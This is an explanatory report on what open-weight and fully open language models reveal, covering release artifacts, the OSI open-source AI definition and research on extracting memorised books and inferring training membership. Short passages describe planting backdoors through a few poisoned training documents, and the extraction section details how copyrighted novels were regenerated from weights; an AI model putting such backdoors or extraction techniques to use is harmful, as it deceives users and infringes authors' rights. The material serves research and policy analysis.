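# What transparency means for open AI models: what can be learned from published weights and training data

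## What is released with an AI model, and what "transparent" can mean

A large language model is a computer program that predicts which word, or piece of a word, comes next in a text. Training stores what the model learns in its weights, which are numbers that, together with the model's architecture, determine its output for a given input. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests. Others let anyone download the weights, which makes the model open-weight even if they release nothing else. A smaller group also publishes the training code and data, and their models are fully open.

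People call models of both kinds transparent, using the word broadly. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on what they disclose, treats transparency as public access to information and openness as public access to at least the weights. Developers of open-weight models disclose more on average, but some prominent ones disclose very little about their models. Knowing how developers build a model and which files this produces helps explain why.

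### How developers train a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an overview of the research for governments, describes how models are usually trained. Developers first collect a very large body of text and clean it by removing duplicates and unwanted material. During pretraining, the model predicts what comes next in that text, and the training program adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a text but makes a poor assistant.

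Post-training covers the later stages of training, which turn the base model into an assistant or a specialized model. Much of it is fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as a collection of radiological images. Developers also reward outputs that human raters prefer or that a program verifies as correct. Anyone who downloads the weights can fine-tune the model further.

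Training text leaves traces in the finished model. Memorisation means that a model has stored training text closely enough to reproduce it. Membership inference means estimating whether a given text or dataset was in the training data. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026), a review of what openness does for security and trust, reports that this method is generally weak against large pretrained models.

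### The parts of a release

An artifact is any file or document that a developer releases. A complete release has nine kinds.

| Artifact | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Weights | Running the model, fine-tuning it and studying its internals |
| Architecture | Laying out the layers and how information passes between them; without it the weights are a heap of numbers |
| Tokenizer | Splitting text into the units (tokens) that the model reads; the developer builds it from a body of text |
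| Inference code | Loading the weights and computing an output |
| Training code | Repeating or checking the steps by which the developer prepared the data and set the weights |
| Pretraining data | Finding out what text the base model learned from |
| Post-training data | Finding out which example answers, ratings and tasks shaped the assistant |
| Checkpoints | Following how the model changed, through copies of the weights saved partway through training |
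| Documentation | Learning in words what the model is for, how the developer trained it and how it did in tests |

*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) describes a model as a stack of blocks holding matrices of numbers. Designers fix in advance how information moves between the blocks (the architecture), and training supplies the numbers (the weights).

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one released with its weights, architecture, tokenizer and inference code, which are together enough to run it. The paper's test is whether a user can feed in any text and get back the probability the model gives to every possible next token. A chat window shows only the generated text. Rebuilding the model from scratch also takes the training code and the data, as Özcan, Petropoulos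 and Reddel point out in *Beyond the Binary* (2025).

"Data" can also mean several things in a release. Some developers publish the text itself, while others publish a list of web addresses whose pages can change or vanish; the books portion of RedPajama, a public training corpus, is no longer available. Zingg and colleagues accept such a list as open data only if outsiders can largely reconstruct the pool of text from it. *Instella* (2025), the paper on a fully open family of models with 3 billion parameters, refers to releasing "data recipes", which are less useful to have than the dataset itself. Even among developers who release a lot, many now train partly on text generated by another company's model. If that model is closed, outsiders cannot trace part of the data's history.

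### Levels of access

Bengio and colleagues arrange the options in seven levels, from a model that nobody outside the company can use to one with every file public. The levels are listed below with some newer examples, mostly from a list that Zingg and colleagues drew up in October 2026.

| Level | What outsiders can do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing; the developer keeps the model to itself | Google's Flamingo |
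| Hosted access | Use the model through one particular application | Midjourney v7 |
| API access | Send requests from their own software | Anthropic's Claude models |
| API access to fine-tuning | Also adapt the model, on the developer's terms | OpenAI's GPT-5 |
| Open-weight | Download the model and run it on their own computers | Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek V4, Moonshot's Kimi K3 |
| Weights, data and code, with use restrictions | Download everything, subject to licence conditions | BigScience's BLOOM |
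| Fully open | Download, use and modify everything for any purpose | Ai2's Olmo |

An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another. Ai2 is the Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit. Some open-weight models are very strong, and OpenUK's *AI Openness* (2026) describes one of them, Kimi K3, as a challenger to the best models of any kind. Authors also use labels differently. Zingg and colleagues call GPT-5 and Claude "fully closed", while Bengio and colleagues keep that term for models with no outside users.

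Ranking models on a single scale of openness is a simplification, because a developer can open or restrict each component separately. OECD's *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models* gives the example of public inference code with closed weights. Zingg and colleagues instead classify models by whether the weights, the data and the "pipeline" are open, where "pipeline" means the code and records of how the developer built the model. They classify Spain's ALIA as having open weights, an open pipeline and closed data, and Zyphra's Zamba2 as having open weights and data but a closed pipeline. They found no notable model with closed weights that had open data or an open pipeline.

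The two lowest rows of the ladder differ only in the licence, which determines what people may do with the files but not what they can find out from them. The best-known attempt to define "open source" for AI covers both. Smith, Patel and colleagues report in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) that the Open Source Initiative asks that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system, but accepts detailed information about the training data in place of the data.

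### Four things that people call transparency

Calling a model transparent can mean that outsiders can get its files, that they know how its developer made it, or that people can describe how it behaves. The most ambitious meaning is that people can explain that behaviour and predict what the model will do in a case nobody has tried. Other authors divide the subject differently. Bengio and colleagues have separate glossary entries for "institutional transparency" (what organisations disclose) and "interpretability" (how far humans can understand a model's inner workings). *Transparency of What?* divides algorithmic transparency into use, data, model and decision.

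One example shows how much the four can differ. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, describes how Google researchers examined what a neural network that labelled photographs had learned about dumbbells. They started with an image of random noise, made two random changes to it, had the network rate which version was more like a dumbbell, and repeated this many times. The resulting pictures showed dumbbells along with forearms and biceps lifting them. The researchers suspected that the network had never been shown a dumbbell without an arm.

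Suppose Google had put this network online as a download. A person with the file would have every weight but would not know which photographs Google had used, and so would not know how the network was made. If Google also released the photographs and the training code, the person would know how it was made, but to learn how often it mislabels a kettle they would still have to run it on pictures of kettles. If they tested it thoroughly on gym photographs and found it right almost every time, they would have an accurate description of its behaviour. But if every one of those photographs included an arm, they could not tell whether the network was responding to the metal or to the biceps, and would have no good basis for predicting what it would do with a dumbbell lying on the floor.

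Language models show the same gaps on a larger scale. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the official documents of 41 model releases against 24 items of information about pretraining. The 27 open-weight releases met an average of 5.19 items. Most gave the size of the training corpus, but only five met the standard for explaining how the developer acquired the data, and none met the standard for describing its mix of subject areas. The 14 releases with substantial access to code and data averaged 16.07. Part of that difference is built into the method, since access to code and data determines both a release's group and some of its points, but the open-weight average is low even without the comparison. Disclosure also does not build up from one release to the next. Meta named the data sources and their proportions for the first Llama but gave no equivalent breakdown for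 the later Llama releases in the audit.

Even when a developer publishes everything, outsiders mostly have to take its word that the published code and data produced the published weights. With ordinary open-source software, a user can often rebuild the program from its code and check that it matches the published one bit for bit. Zingg and colleagues explain that this fails for language models because retraining is very expensive and current training is non-deterministic. The same code and data will almost certainly give different weights the second time, so a mismatch does not prove that the developer published the wrong files. Researchers have made verifiable training work for models of about 1 billion parameters, but it is expensive for the verifier and not yet practical for the largest models.

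Outsiders can still search the published data and repeat part of the training to check whether the results roughly match. Some people argue that the mere chance of detection keeps developers honest, but Zingg and colleagues doubt it because the chance is small. Their doubt seems strongest for something a developer has deliberately hidden, since a false statement about which languages a corpus contains is easy to catch once the corpus is public.

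Even a complete and honest account of training is not enough to determine what the model can do. Bengio and colleagues use the term "emergent capabilities" for abilities that appear unexpectedly during training and would be hard to predict even for someone who knew every detail of it. A model that does well in tests can also have a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. According to Zingg and colleagues, a few poisoned documents in the training data are often enough to plant one. A tester who never tries the trigger will describe the model's ordinary behaviour correctly but miss the backdoor.

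A customer with only API access can also test a closed model at length and describe its behaviour well, without first having any of its files.

### Creel's three forms of transparency

Creel, a philosopher of science, distinguishes three forms of transparency for a program. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn an input into an output. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, with the actual hardware and input data.

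Each kind of transparency can fail by itself. Climate modellers patch their programs so often, just to keep them working, that the overall algorithm becomes hard to state. Cosmologists found errors in the code of standard software only when they ran the same calculation in two packages and compared the answers. On balloon-borne telescopes, cosmic rays flip bits in the hardware and corrupt the data, and reading the code would not reveal this.

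Having one form of transparency does not guarantee another. Creel disagrees here with the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who held that breaking a program down into acceptable steps would make the whole understandable. A neural network is a good counterexample. A patient person with the weights and an input image could follow every neuron's response through a small network and arrive at the right label, but still not know why the network gets it right or how much each neuron contributed.

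Creel sets secrecy aside and examines the opacity that skilled people face even when they have the program. With a downloaded language model, secrecy and opacity mix because there are two programs to understand, the one that did the training and the finished model. Creel notes that a machine-learning system contains at least two such algorithms. Her distinction applies to an open-weight download roughly as follows.

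| Form | The training process | The finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Known in outline: adjust the weights until predictions improve | Mostly unknown: nobody can write down the rules that lead from a prompt to an answer |
| Structural | Unknown without the training code | Partly known: the user can trace each calculation, but not what it contributes |
| Run | Unknown without the data, their order and the training logs | Known for the user's own runs: the prompt, settings, hardware and exact weights |

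The bottom right-hand cell shows the clearest gain over an API. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* describes a closed model's API as a hidden procedure, which may include several models and processing before and after them. The provider can also change or withdraw the model. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists among the benefits of open weights that providers cannot change or withdraw a copy already in use. That may be all the transparency a scientist needs to repeat an experiment next year.

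A fully open release provides much of the information about how a model was trained, but leaves the finished model's algorithm about as obscure as before. Even with all the data and code, a researcher may still not understand why training led to these particular weights. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes this opacity of learning from the opacity of a network's predictions, and argues that philosophers have analysed it far less thoroughly.

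Creel argues that partial transparency can be enough for a purpose if it reveals what that purpose requires. One of her examples is LIME, which explains a single decision of an opaque program by fitting a much simpler model to the program's behaviour on similar inputs. For a diagnostic system, LIME might show that sneezing and headache, without fatigue, led to a diagnosis of flu. A doctor can use that explanation, but it would be little help to an engineer looking for a fault inside the system.

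She counts the dumbbell pictures as a gain in run transparency because they exposed a feature of the training photographs. This classification is slightly odd, since the method works on the trained network and needs no record of the training run. But the method also means that the "unknown" entries in the training column are not always final, because people with the weights can sometimes work out things about the training data that the developer never published.

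## The Open Source AI Definition and its rule on training data

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), an American nonprofit, has maintained the definition of open-source software since 1998. In October 2024 it published version 1.0 of the Open Source AI Definition. Most of the argument since then has been over what developers must release about their training data.

### What version 1.0 requires

The definition starts from four freedoms, which OSI took from the free-software movement. Anyone may use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. These permissions are worth little to someone who has nothing to work on, so people must also have the "preferred form" for making modifications. For ordinary software that form is the source code, the text that programmers write and edit. A machine-learning system has no single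 file like this, and OSI names three elements instead:

- **Data information:** details about the training data.
- **Code:** the complete source code for training and running the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data.
- **Parameters:** the weights and other settings. Checkpoints are an example of what a developer might add.

A developer cannot avoid the first two by calling a release "open source weights", because the same requirements apply to weights alone.

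Data information must be detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". In particular, it must contain:

1. A complete description of all the training data, including any that the developer cannot share. This covers provenance, scope and characteristics, how the developer obtained and selected the data, and the methods of labelling, processing and filtering.
2. A list of all the publicly available training data and where to get them.
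3. A list of all the training data that third parties can supply, even for a fee, and where to get them.

Benhamou and Reymond (2025), in *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0*, call the list "rather expansive" and point out that it has no exception for trade secrets. They consider it stricter than the "sufficiently detailed summary" of training content that EU law requires. But a developer can satisfy all three points without publishing any of the data.

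### How the wording changed

In draft 0.0.6, from March 2024, the Open Source Initiative listed "data" as a precondition. By "data" it meant "sufficiently detailed information on how the system was trained", and it listed the datasets themselves as optional. A reader in the forum thread *A new draft of the Open Source AI Definition* asked how data could be both required and optional, and guessed correctly that developers would have to name their data but not release it.

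In the thread *The data requirement*, another commenter complained that "sufficiently detailed information" meant nothing unless the definition said what the information was for. The commenter wanted enough detail for someone to replicate the entire dataset. One respondent conceded that the draft contained "really just a transparency requirement", with wording borrowed from the EU's AI Act, but asked how replication would work with federated learning, where a model learns from data that stays on many separate machines and there is no central dataset to replicate.

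Draft 0.0.7.1 still gave no purpose. In draft 0.0.8, the Open Source Initiative (OSI) added one, which was that a skilled person should be able to "recreate a substantially equivalent system using the same or similar data". The commenter had asked for enough information to rebuild the dataset, but OSI asked for enough to rebuild the system, which someone might do with different data. In the first release candidate, OSI changed "recreate" to "build", dropped the words about similar data and added the three-part list. In version 1.0, it changed the "detailed" description of the data to a "complete" one.

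The choice to leave out the datasets goes back to a vote in early 2024. Four groups of volunteers each examined one system: the language models BLOOM, Llama 2 and Pythia, and the computer-vision library OpenCV. They voted on which components people need to use, study, modify and share it. In its report on the process, the Open Source Initiative says the vote ranked training code, inference code, architecture and weights as "required" and training datasets as "maybe required". It says it drew the line above "maybe required" arbitrarily, to test whether a definition that did not require the dataset would still admit Pythia, whose dataset faced a legal challenge in the United States, while keeping out Grok, Phi and Llama.

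OSI's board had also insisted on real examples of systems that qualify. A commenter in the thread on draft 0.0.6 doubted that the board would approve a definition "containing a null set of meaningful AI systems". So OSI partly fitted the rule to the models it wanted to admit. That is a sensible way to write a usable standard, but it doesn't settle whether studying a model requires its training data. Some participants objected to the vote itself, calling the process undemocratic and the selection of volunteers biased.

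### The case for leaving the data out

In August 2024, with draft 0.0.9, OSI decided to treat training data as "a benefit, not a requirement". Its main reason was that the law often lets developers train on data that they may not republish. The Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) explains that EU copyright law allows training on copyrighted material but not redistributing it. Patients may agree to let a developer train a medical model on their records but not publish them. Works that are in the public domain in one country may also still be under copyright in another.

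Pythia was trained on the Pile, a dataset that went offline after an allegation of copyright infringement, although sharing it appeared to be legal in Japan. In *Explaining the concept of Data information*, the Open Source Initiative (OSI) asks whether a model trained on such a dataset would be open source only in Japan, and whether it would stop being open source when the dataset disappeared. OSI also suspects that closed companies trained on much the same questionable material. This is far harder to prove, so developers who disclose their data face legal risk that secretive ones avoid.

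The Open Source Initiative's other argument does not depend on the law. People who want to change a trained model can fine-tune its weights, so they do not necessarily go back to the original text. When the organization announced draft 0.0.9, it described training data as valuable for studying a system but not part of the preferred form for modifying it, because the model has already learned what was in the data.

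The legal argument is a good one for medical records and copyrighted books, but it does not explain why a developer should be allowed to withhold data that it is free to publish. OSI's own documents are inconsistent on whether it may. *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* says that data anyone can copy and reshare "must be shared", while version 1.0 of the definition requires only descriptions and lists. Suppose a company writes a million example conversations for post-training and withholds them, though it could lawfully publish them. If it describes them completely, it seems to meet the definition as written but not the requirement in the FAQ.

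### The case that data are the source

FOSS Force (2025) lists the lack of a training data requirement first among the main criticisms of version 1.0. It reports that Amanda Brock, who heads OpenUK, and Bruce Perens, who wrote the original definition of open-source software, were still unconvinced by the definition a year after its release.

One commenter on draft 0.0.9 explained the objection by comparing models to PostgreSQL, an open-source database. If every compiled copy of PostgreSQL vanished, programmers could rebuild it from the source code. If a model's weights vanished and its developer had kept the data secret, nobody else could recreate them. On this view, the weights correspond to the compiled program, and the training data and code together correspond to the source code. The commenter added that fine-tuning is a poor substitute for changing the source, because training a finished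 model on new text produces different weights than including that text from the start.

A second commenter rejected "substantially equivalent", arguing that an equivalent system is still a different one, just as Google's Chrome browser is not open source merely because the related Chromium is. This commenter wanted enough information for "an exact copy", including the random numbers used in training, and cited research showing that someone can plant an undetectable backdoor in a model. Another participant asked whether an exact copy was possible. For large language models it mostly is not, because training is non-deterministic, so the exact-copy rule would exclude almost every model. The security concern is still valid, because a developer can describe a web crawl accurately without knowing that it contains a few poisoned documents, and outsiders can only look for them if they have the text.

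Barker (2024) reports a discussion at OggCamp, a British open-source event, where most contributors thought that open-source AI should include its training data. One person compared the data to research notes that a programmer makes while writing software and has no duty to publish. The comparison is weak because training text is used to set the model's weights, unlike a programmer's notes, which are never compiled into the software.

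OSI replies in its FAQ that training data are not source code. People write a program line by line, whereas a model acquires its behaviour in ways that even its developers cannot reliably repeat. OSI also argues that requiring data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche of models trained only on open data, and that anyone who wants a stricter standard can build one on top of its definition. The niche has since grown somewhat. In 2025 OSI welcomed the Common Pile, an open dataset from the research group EleutherAI, and described Ai2's Olmo as trained entirely on open datasets. But in May 2026 RedMonk's *What the OSS Summit Says About OSS in 2026* found no consensus on data licences, or even on who should decide about them.

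Much of this disagreement comes from the phrase "preferred form to make modifications". The definition makes access to that form the precondition for all four freedoms, including the freedom to study. This works for ordinary software because programmers use the same source code to understand a program and to change it. A language model's weights are the best material for changing it quickly, but its training data is best for finding out what it learned from. OSI acknowledged this value of the data in 2024 but based the rule on modification.

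In September 2026 the Open Source Initiative (OSI) placed much more emphasis on studying models. Its essay *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) argues that downloadable weights let people run a model on their own hardware and fine-tune it, but not fully study it. The weights give some insight into why a model produced a certain output or whether to trust it, but fully inspecting the model also requires the code and "the training data or information". The essay gives the example of an experiment on Olmo in which researchers added new facts to the training data and observed how the model memorised and forgot them.

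The Olmo experiment is a good argument for releasing more than weights, but the researchers used the full dataset and the checkpoints, and version 1.0 of the definition requires neither. A developer could meet the definition and still leave outsiders unable to repeat the experiment on its model. The essay also seems too optimistic about explaining outputs, because the code and data can help find training text that resembles an answer but don't show how the network produced it.

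### What "substantially equivalent" could mean

Version 1.0 does not define how to measure equivalence. Identical weights cannot be the standard, for the reason already given. Equal scores on a set of benchmarks would be easy to check, but two models can have the same average score and differ in which books they have memorised or which people their outputs are biased against. Similar answers to every possible prompt would be a much better standard, but there are too many possible prompts to check.

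OSI's examples suggest a looser standard. In one, a model trained on data licensed from Reddit would qualify if the developer disclosed enough for others to build an equivalent from the Reddit pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. OSI's FAQ also says that a hospital should be able to create a dataset with the same structure as the original from its own patients. Suppose the original data came from a hospital that treats mostly elderly men, and the new data from one that treats mostly young women. Both hospitals could end up with a working diagnostic model, but the two models would probably make different mistakes. If the first model misdiagnoses someone, a researcher will not learn the cause by examining the second. "Equivalent" here seems to mean that the new system does the same job about as well, which is useful to a hospital that wants the tool but much less useful to anyone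 investigating the original.

The term "skilled person" does little to make the test more precise. OSI's FAQ defines this person as someone with the current knowledge, experience and competence for a given duty. Patent law uses a similar standard, but there patent offices and courts decide what such a person could do. The definition also does not specify how much computing power the person has. Few reviewers could pay to retrain a leading model, so they will normally have to judge from the documents whether a rebuild would succeed.

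Volunteer reviewers found even that hard in 2024. They examined 13 systems that called themselves open, and most could not finish because they could not find the necessary documents. Some of the reviewers worked for the developers, and LLM360, the group behind Amber and CrystalCoder, certified itself. OSI also changed its verdict on Falcon, a model from the United Arab Emirates. While draft 0.0.8 was current, OSI wrote that Falcon would fail even with a suitable licence because its developer did not share data information. After the release of version 1.0, OSI's FAQ listed Falcon among the models that would probably pass if their terms changed. OSI did not give a reason for the change in either text.

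The Open Source Initiative (OSI) now reviews licences and other legal terms, and does not certify individual systems. Its announcement of version 1.0 left that to "community-led, open and public evaluations" (Open Source Initiative, 2024). nickvidal invited the public on OSI's behalf to submit systems and assess them together, in *How to contribute* on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* argues that this kind of standard needs a process for checking whether systems comply. Until one exists, the three-part list is the more useful half of the rule, because a reader can check whether a developer has stated where its data came from without having to guess what a skilled person could build.

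A person can successfully rebuild a model without understanding it. Suppose the developer of the photograph-labelling network that associated dumbbells with arms had published its training code and an accurate description of its data, listing the number of pictures for each label and their source, gym websites. A skilled person could gather similar pictures and train a second network that does the same job. It would probably have the same fault, because gym pictures tend to show people lifting things, and the builder might never notice. Someone who looked through the original photographs could notice that every dumbbell appeared with an arm attached, even without the money or skill to train a network. Neither person would know how the network combines metal and forearm when it chooses a label.

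### The Model Openness Framework

The Model Openness Framework, a Linux Foundation project from 2024, classifies models by which files are available rather than by whether someone could rebuild the model. It uses a list of components and three classes, each of which includes everything in the one below it.

| Class | What it adds |
|---|---|
| I: Open Science | Training data, the code that prepared them, checkpoints and a research paper |
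| II: Open Tooling | Code for training, running and evaluating the model, supporting libraries and evaluation data |
| III: Open Model | Architecture, final weights, and documents such as a model card, data card and technical report |

A model card briefly describes what a model is for and how it performs, and a data card does the same for a dataset. The components must also have suitable licences.

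OSI's volunteers voted on components from an early version of the framework's list, and OSI aligned its own checklist with that list. The main difference is that OSI insists on a single threshold for what counts as open source. Stefano Maffulli, then its executive director, argued in 2025 that Linux and BSD have different kinds of licence but both clearly count as open source. One reason to want a threshold is that the EU's AI Act exempts open-source AI from some duties, and a regulator has to know whether the exemption applies. Benhamou and Reymond call OSI's approach "take it or leave it" and would prefer tiers, because few projects may be able to meet the full set of requirements.

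The classes are more informative than OSI's label for someone who wants to learn about a model. A Class II label means that the training code is available but the training data may not be, while OSI's label does not show whether the data are public. OSI's definition requires the code that prepared the data and a full description of the data, but not the data themselves, so its requirements fall between Classes I and II. However, a vague data card counts the same as a thorough one under the framework, whereas OSI specifies what a description has to cover.

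### Which models qualify

In OSI's 2024 exercise, Pythia, Olmo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5 passed. BLOOM and StarCoder2 needed only a change of licence to pass, and OSI later said the same of Falcon. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed. OSI stressed that these results were not certifications. All these versions are now old, but OSI still named Olmo as open-source AI in September 2026. Switzerland's national model, Apertus, looks like another candidate, since its makers released the weights, data and training code.

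The popular open-weight models do not appear to meet OSI's AI definition. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none with the data recipe that the definition calls for. It is hard to tell exactly what Mozilla checked, because the accompanying chart lists the ten points of OSI's older software definition, but the finding is consistent with the low disclosure that Islam and Zaman measured. Half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's data have an OSI-approved licence, but OSI's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) warns that this does not mean they meet the AI definition.

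Judging by their released files, Olmo belongs in Class I of the Model Openness Framework, and Apertus probably does too. Without training code, an open-weight release such as DeepSeek V4 or Kimi K3 can reach Class III at most, and only if its licence and documents are good enough. Pythia passed OSI's test with its dataset offline, which OSI meant the test to allow, but it is harder to classify under a framework that requires the data themselves.

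The Open Source Initiative (OSI) may still change its rule on training data. In early 2025 it called version 1.0 "a conversation starter" and planned to fix the definition's major issues by the end of 2026 (Open Source Initiative, 2025). In autumn 2026 it was still collecting views on the definition's future at small discussions (Open Source Initiative, *Open Source AI Salons*, 2026), where participants may share what they hear but not name the speaker.

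## Memorised books and recovered datasets: how much training text can be read from weights

When the developer of an open-weight model doesn't publish or fully describe its training data, outsiders have to infer from the weights what the model was trained on. Researchers have had their clearest success with famous books.

### Measuring whether a model has memorised a passage

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles. Meta used Books3 to train its Llama models, and EleutherAI used it to train Pythia. The researchers drew half the books at random and picked the rest by hand, including books by authors who were suing Meta, well-known titles and some obscure ones.

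The usual test for memorisation gives a model the beginning of a passage, lets it write the continuation it rates most probable, and checks for an exact match. The answer is only a yes or a no. Cooper and colleagues instead computed how probable the true continuation was. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, so the probability of a longer continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated from the prompt and all the tokens before it:

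P(continuation) = P(token 1) × P(token 2) × … × P(token 50)

If a continuation has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the model will produce all three in 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36, or 36%, of attempts. A 50-token continuation has a probability of about 0.5% if every token has a probability of 0.9, and about one in a quadrillion if every token has a probability of 0.5. It can only have a sizeable probability if almost every token has a probability close to 1. When text from the training data has a sizeable probability, the model has almost always memorised it.

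The researchers counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%, an average of about 87% per token. Anyone with the weights can calculate this from a single run over the passage, which gives all the token probabilities, instead of prompting the model a thousand times. To cover a whole book, the researchers cut it into overlapping passages of 100 tokens, starting a new one every 10 characters, and used the first 50 tokens of each as the prompt and the last 50 as the target. *The Great Gatsby* gives roughly 27,000 passages. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall within at least one extracted target.

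They also checked for false positives by running the method on Llama models with books published in 2025, after Meta had finished collecting the training data. In one of these, Emily Henry's *Great Big Beautiful Life*, only the copyright notice and some popular quotations came within a factor of a trillion of the threshold. They also tried Phi-4, which Microsoft did not train on whole copyrighted books. The only passages it reproduced from Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* were widely copied quotations, such as verses from the King James Bible and part of a speech by Barack Obama.

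### Most books hardly at all, a few almost whole

Most of the models have not memorised most of the books. Even Llama 3.1 70B, which memorised the most, reproduces only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3, but the share varies greatly between books. The table shows the share of two novels that three models reproduce at different probability levels. *Sandman Slim* is by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta.

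| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
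| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

At the 0.1% threshold, Llama 3.1 70B covers 96.3% of *Harry Potter*. The researchers then tried to generate the whole novel in a single run, starting from the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D". They had the model write 50 tokens at a time and fed its output back in as the next prompt. It tended to stop at the end of a chapter, so their program inserted the next chapter heading. The result matched the 304-page book almost word for word, scoring 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Their method chooses tokens without randomness, so anyone who repeats the procedure should get the same text.

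This was an extreme case. About half of *The Alchemist* can be extracted from Llama 3.1 70B, but only 4% and 6% from two models of similar size, DeepSeek V1 67B and Qwen 2.5 72B. The developers of those two models have not disclosed whether they used Books3. Cooper and colleagues conclude that both models trained on at least parts of some of the books. That seems right, but those parts may have come from sources other than copies of the books. The seven largest models all reproduced the same two stretches of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, and the researchers found that both contain famous lines copied widely across the web. A successful extraction is therefore very good evidence that a passage was in the training data, but much weaker evidence of where the developer got it.

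In the copyright suits, authors describe the models as machines that store copies of their works, and companies describe the weights as statistical correlations. Each description fits some books and some models. All 14 models date from 2024 or earlier. They can't be used to estimate how much a current model has memorised, because developers can reduce memorisation by removing duplicates from the training text.

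### What a failed extraction leaves open

All three models in the table were trained on *Sandman Slim*, but each reproduces less than 0.5% of it. Someone using extraction to check whether Meta had trained on Kadrey's novel would probably have wrongly concluded that it had not. Models cannot memorise everything in their very large training sets, and researchers do not fully understand why they memorise some texts and not others.

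The result also depends on prompt length. For Llama 3.1 70B, coverage of *Beloved* rises from about 12.5% with 50-token prompts to nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. Even with the longest prompts, long stretches of *We Were Eight Years in Power* never reached the threshold.

A later paper, *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026), looked for memorisation at probabilities far below 0.1%. The researchers compared each of four books with a newer book by the same author that Llama 3.1 could not have seen. For example, they compared *The Hunger Games* with *Sunrise on the Reaping*, after removing the newer book's quotations from Poe's "The Raven" and other older text. The most probable passage left in the newer book showed how well the model could guess unseen writing in that author's style, so any passage of the older book with a higher probability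 counted as memorised. For Llama 3.1 70B, these cut-offs were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹.

By this measure the model has memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book would be likely to appear within 100,000 attempts at each passage. A program making a thousand attempts a second would need nearly seven times the age of the universe to be likely to produce a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹. Most of the memorised text will therefore never appear in the model's output, but anyone with the weights can calculate that it is there. The evidence is weakest for passages just above the cut-off, because each cut-off is based on a single newer book. Even with a cut-off 100,000 times higher, 55.6% of the novel still counts as memorised.

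The same method found only one passage from *Killer Instinct*, the fourth book, although Books3 contains it. The weights may hold no usable trace of the rest of its wording, or a different prompt might find more.

Researchers can also err in the other direction and overestimate memorisation if they test passages that are too short. Cooper and colleagues gave Olmo 2 32B the beginnings of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it completed the next 10 tokens exactly. Ai2 publishes Olmo's training data, so the researchers knew which passages were in it. The model completed 7.5% of the passages in the training data and about 1.8% of those outside it, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was ordinary predictability. When the test covered the next 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

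### Membership inference

Extraction only works on text that a model can recite. Membership inference tries to detect the much larger body of text that shaped the weights without being stored word for word. The tester calculates a score for a text, and a good score suggests that the developer trained on it. The simplest score is how well the model predicts the text, because training on a text improves the model's predictions of it. But the model also predicts clichés well, whether or not they were in the training data. An old correction called Zlib compares the model's prediction error with the text's size after ordinary file compression, since repetitive text is easy both to predict and to compress.

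Researchers usually report the result as an AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the test gives a better score to a random text from the training data than to a random text from outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Some early papers reported AUCs of around 0.8 for language models, but many of them took their training texts and unseen texts from different periods. WikiMIA, a widely used test set, used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as the training texts and articles from after 2023 as the unseen ones. These differ in subject and style, and a test can separate them by recognising mentions of recent events. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Das and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the word counts of such articles, without access to a language model. It identified 94.7% of the older articles while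 mislabelling only 5% of the newer ones, far better than the best published test that used a model.

Wang and colleagues used checkpoints to remove the difference in dates. EleutherAI shuffled Pythia's training text and published both the order and the intermediate weights. Wang's team took the checkpoint at step 97,000 and compared text that Pythia had already been trained on with text that came later in the order. Because of the shuffle, the two groups differ only by chance. Classifiers without access to the model could no longer tell them apart. The team also tried six membership tests on Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and none did significantly better than guessing.

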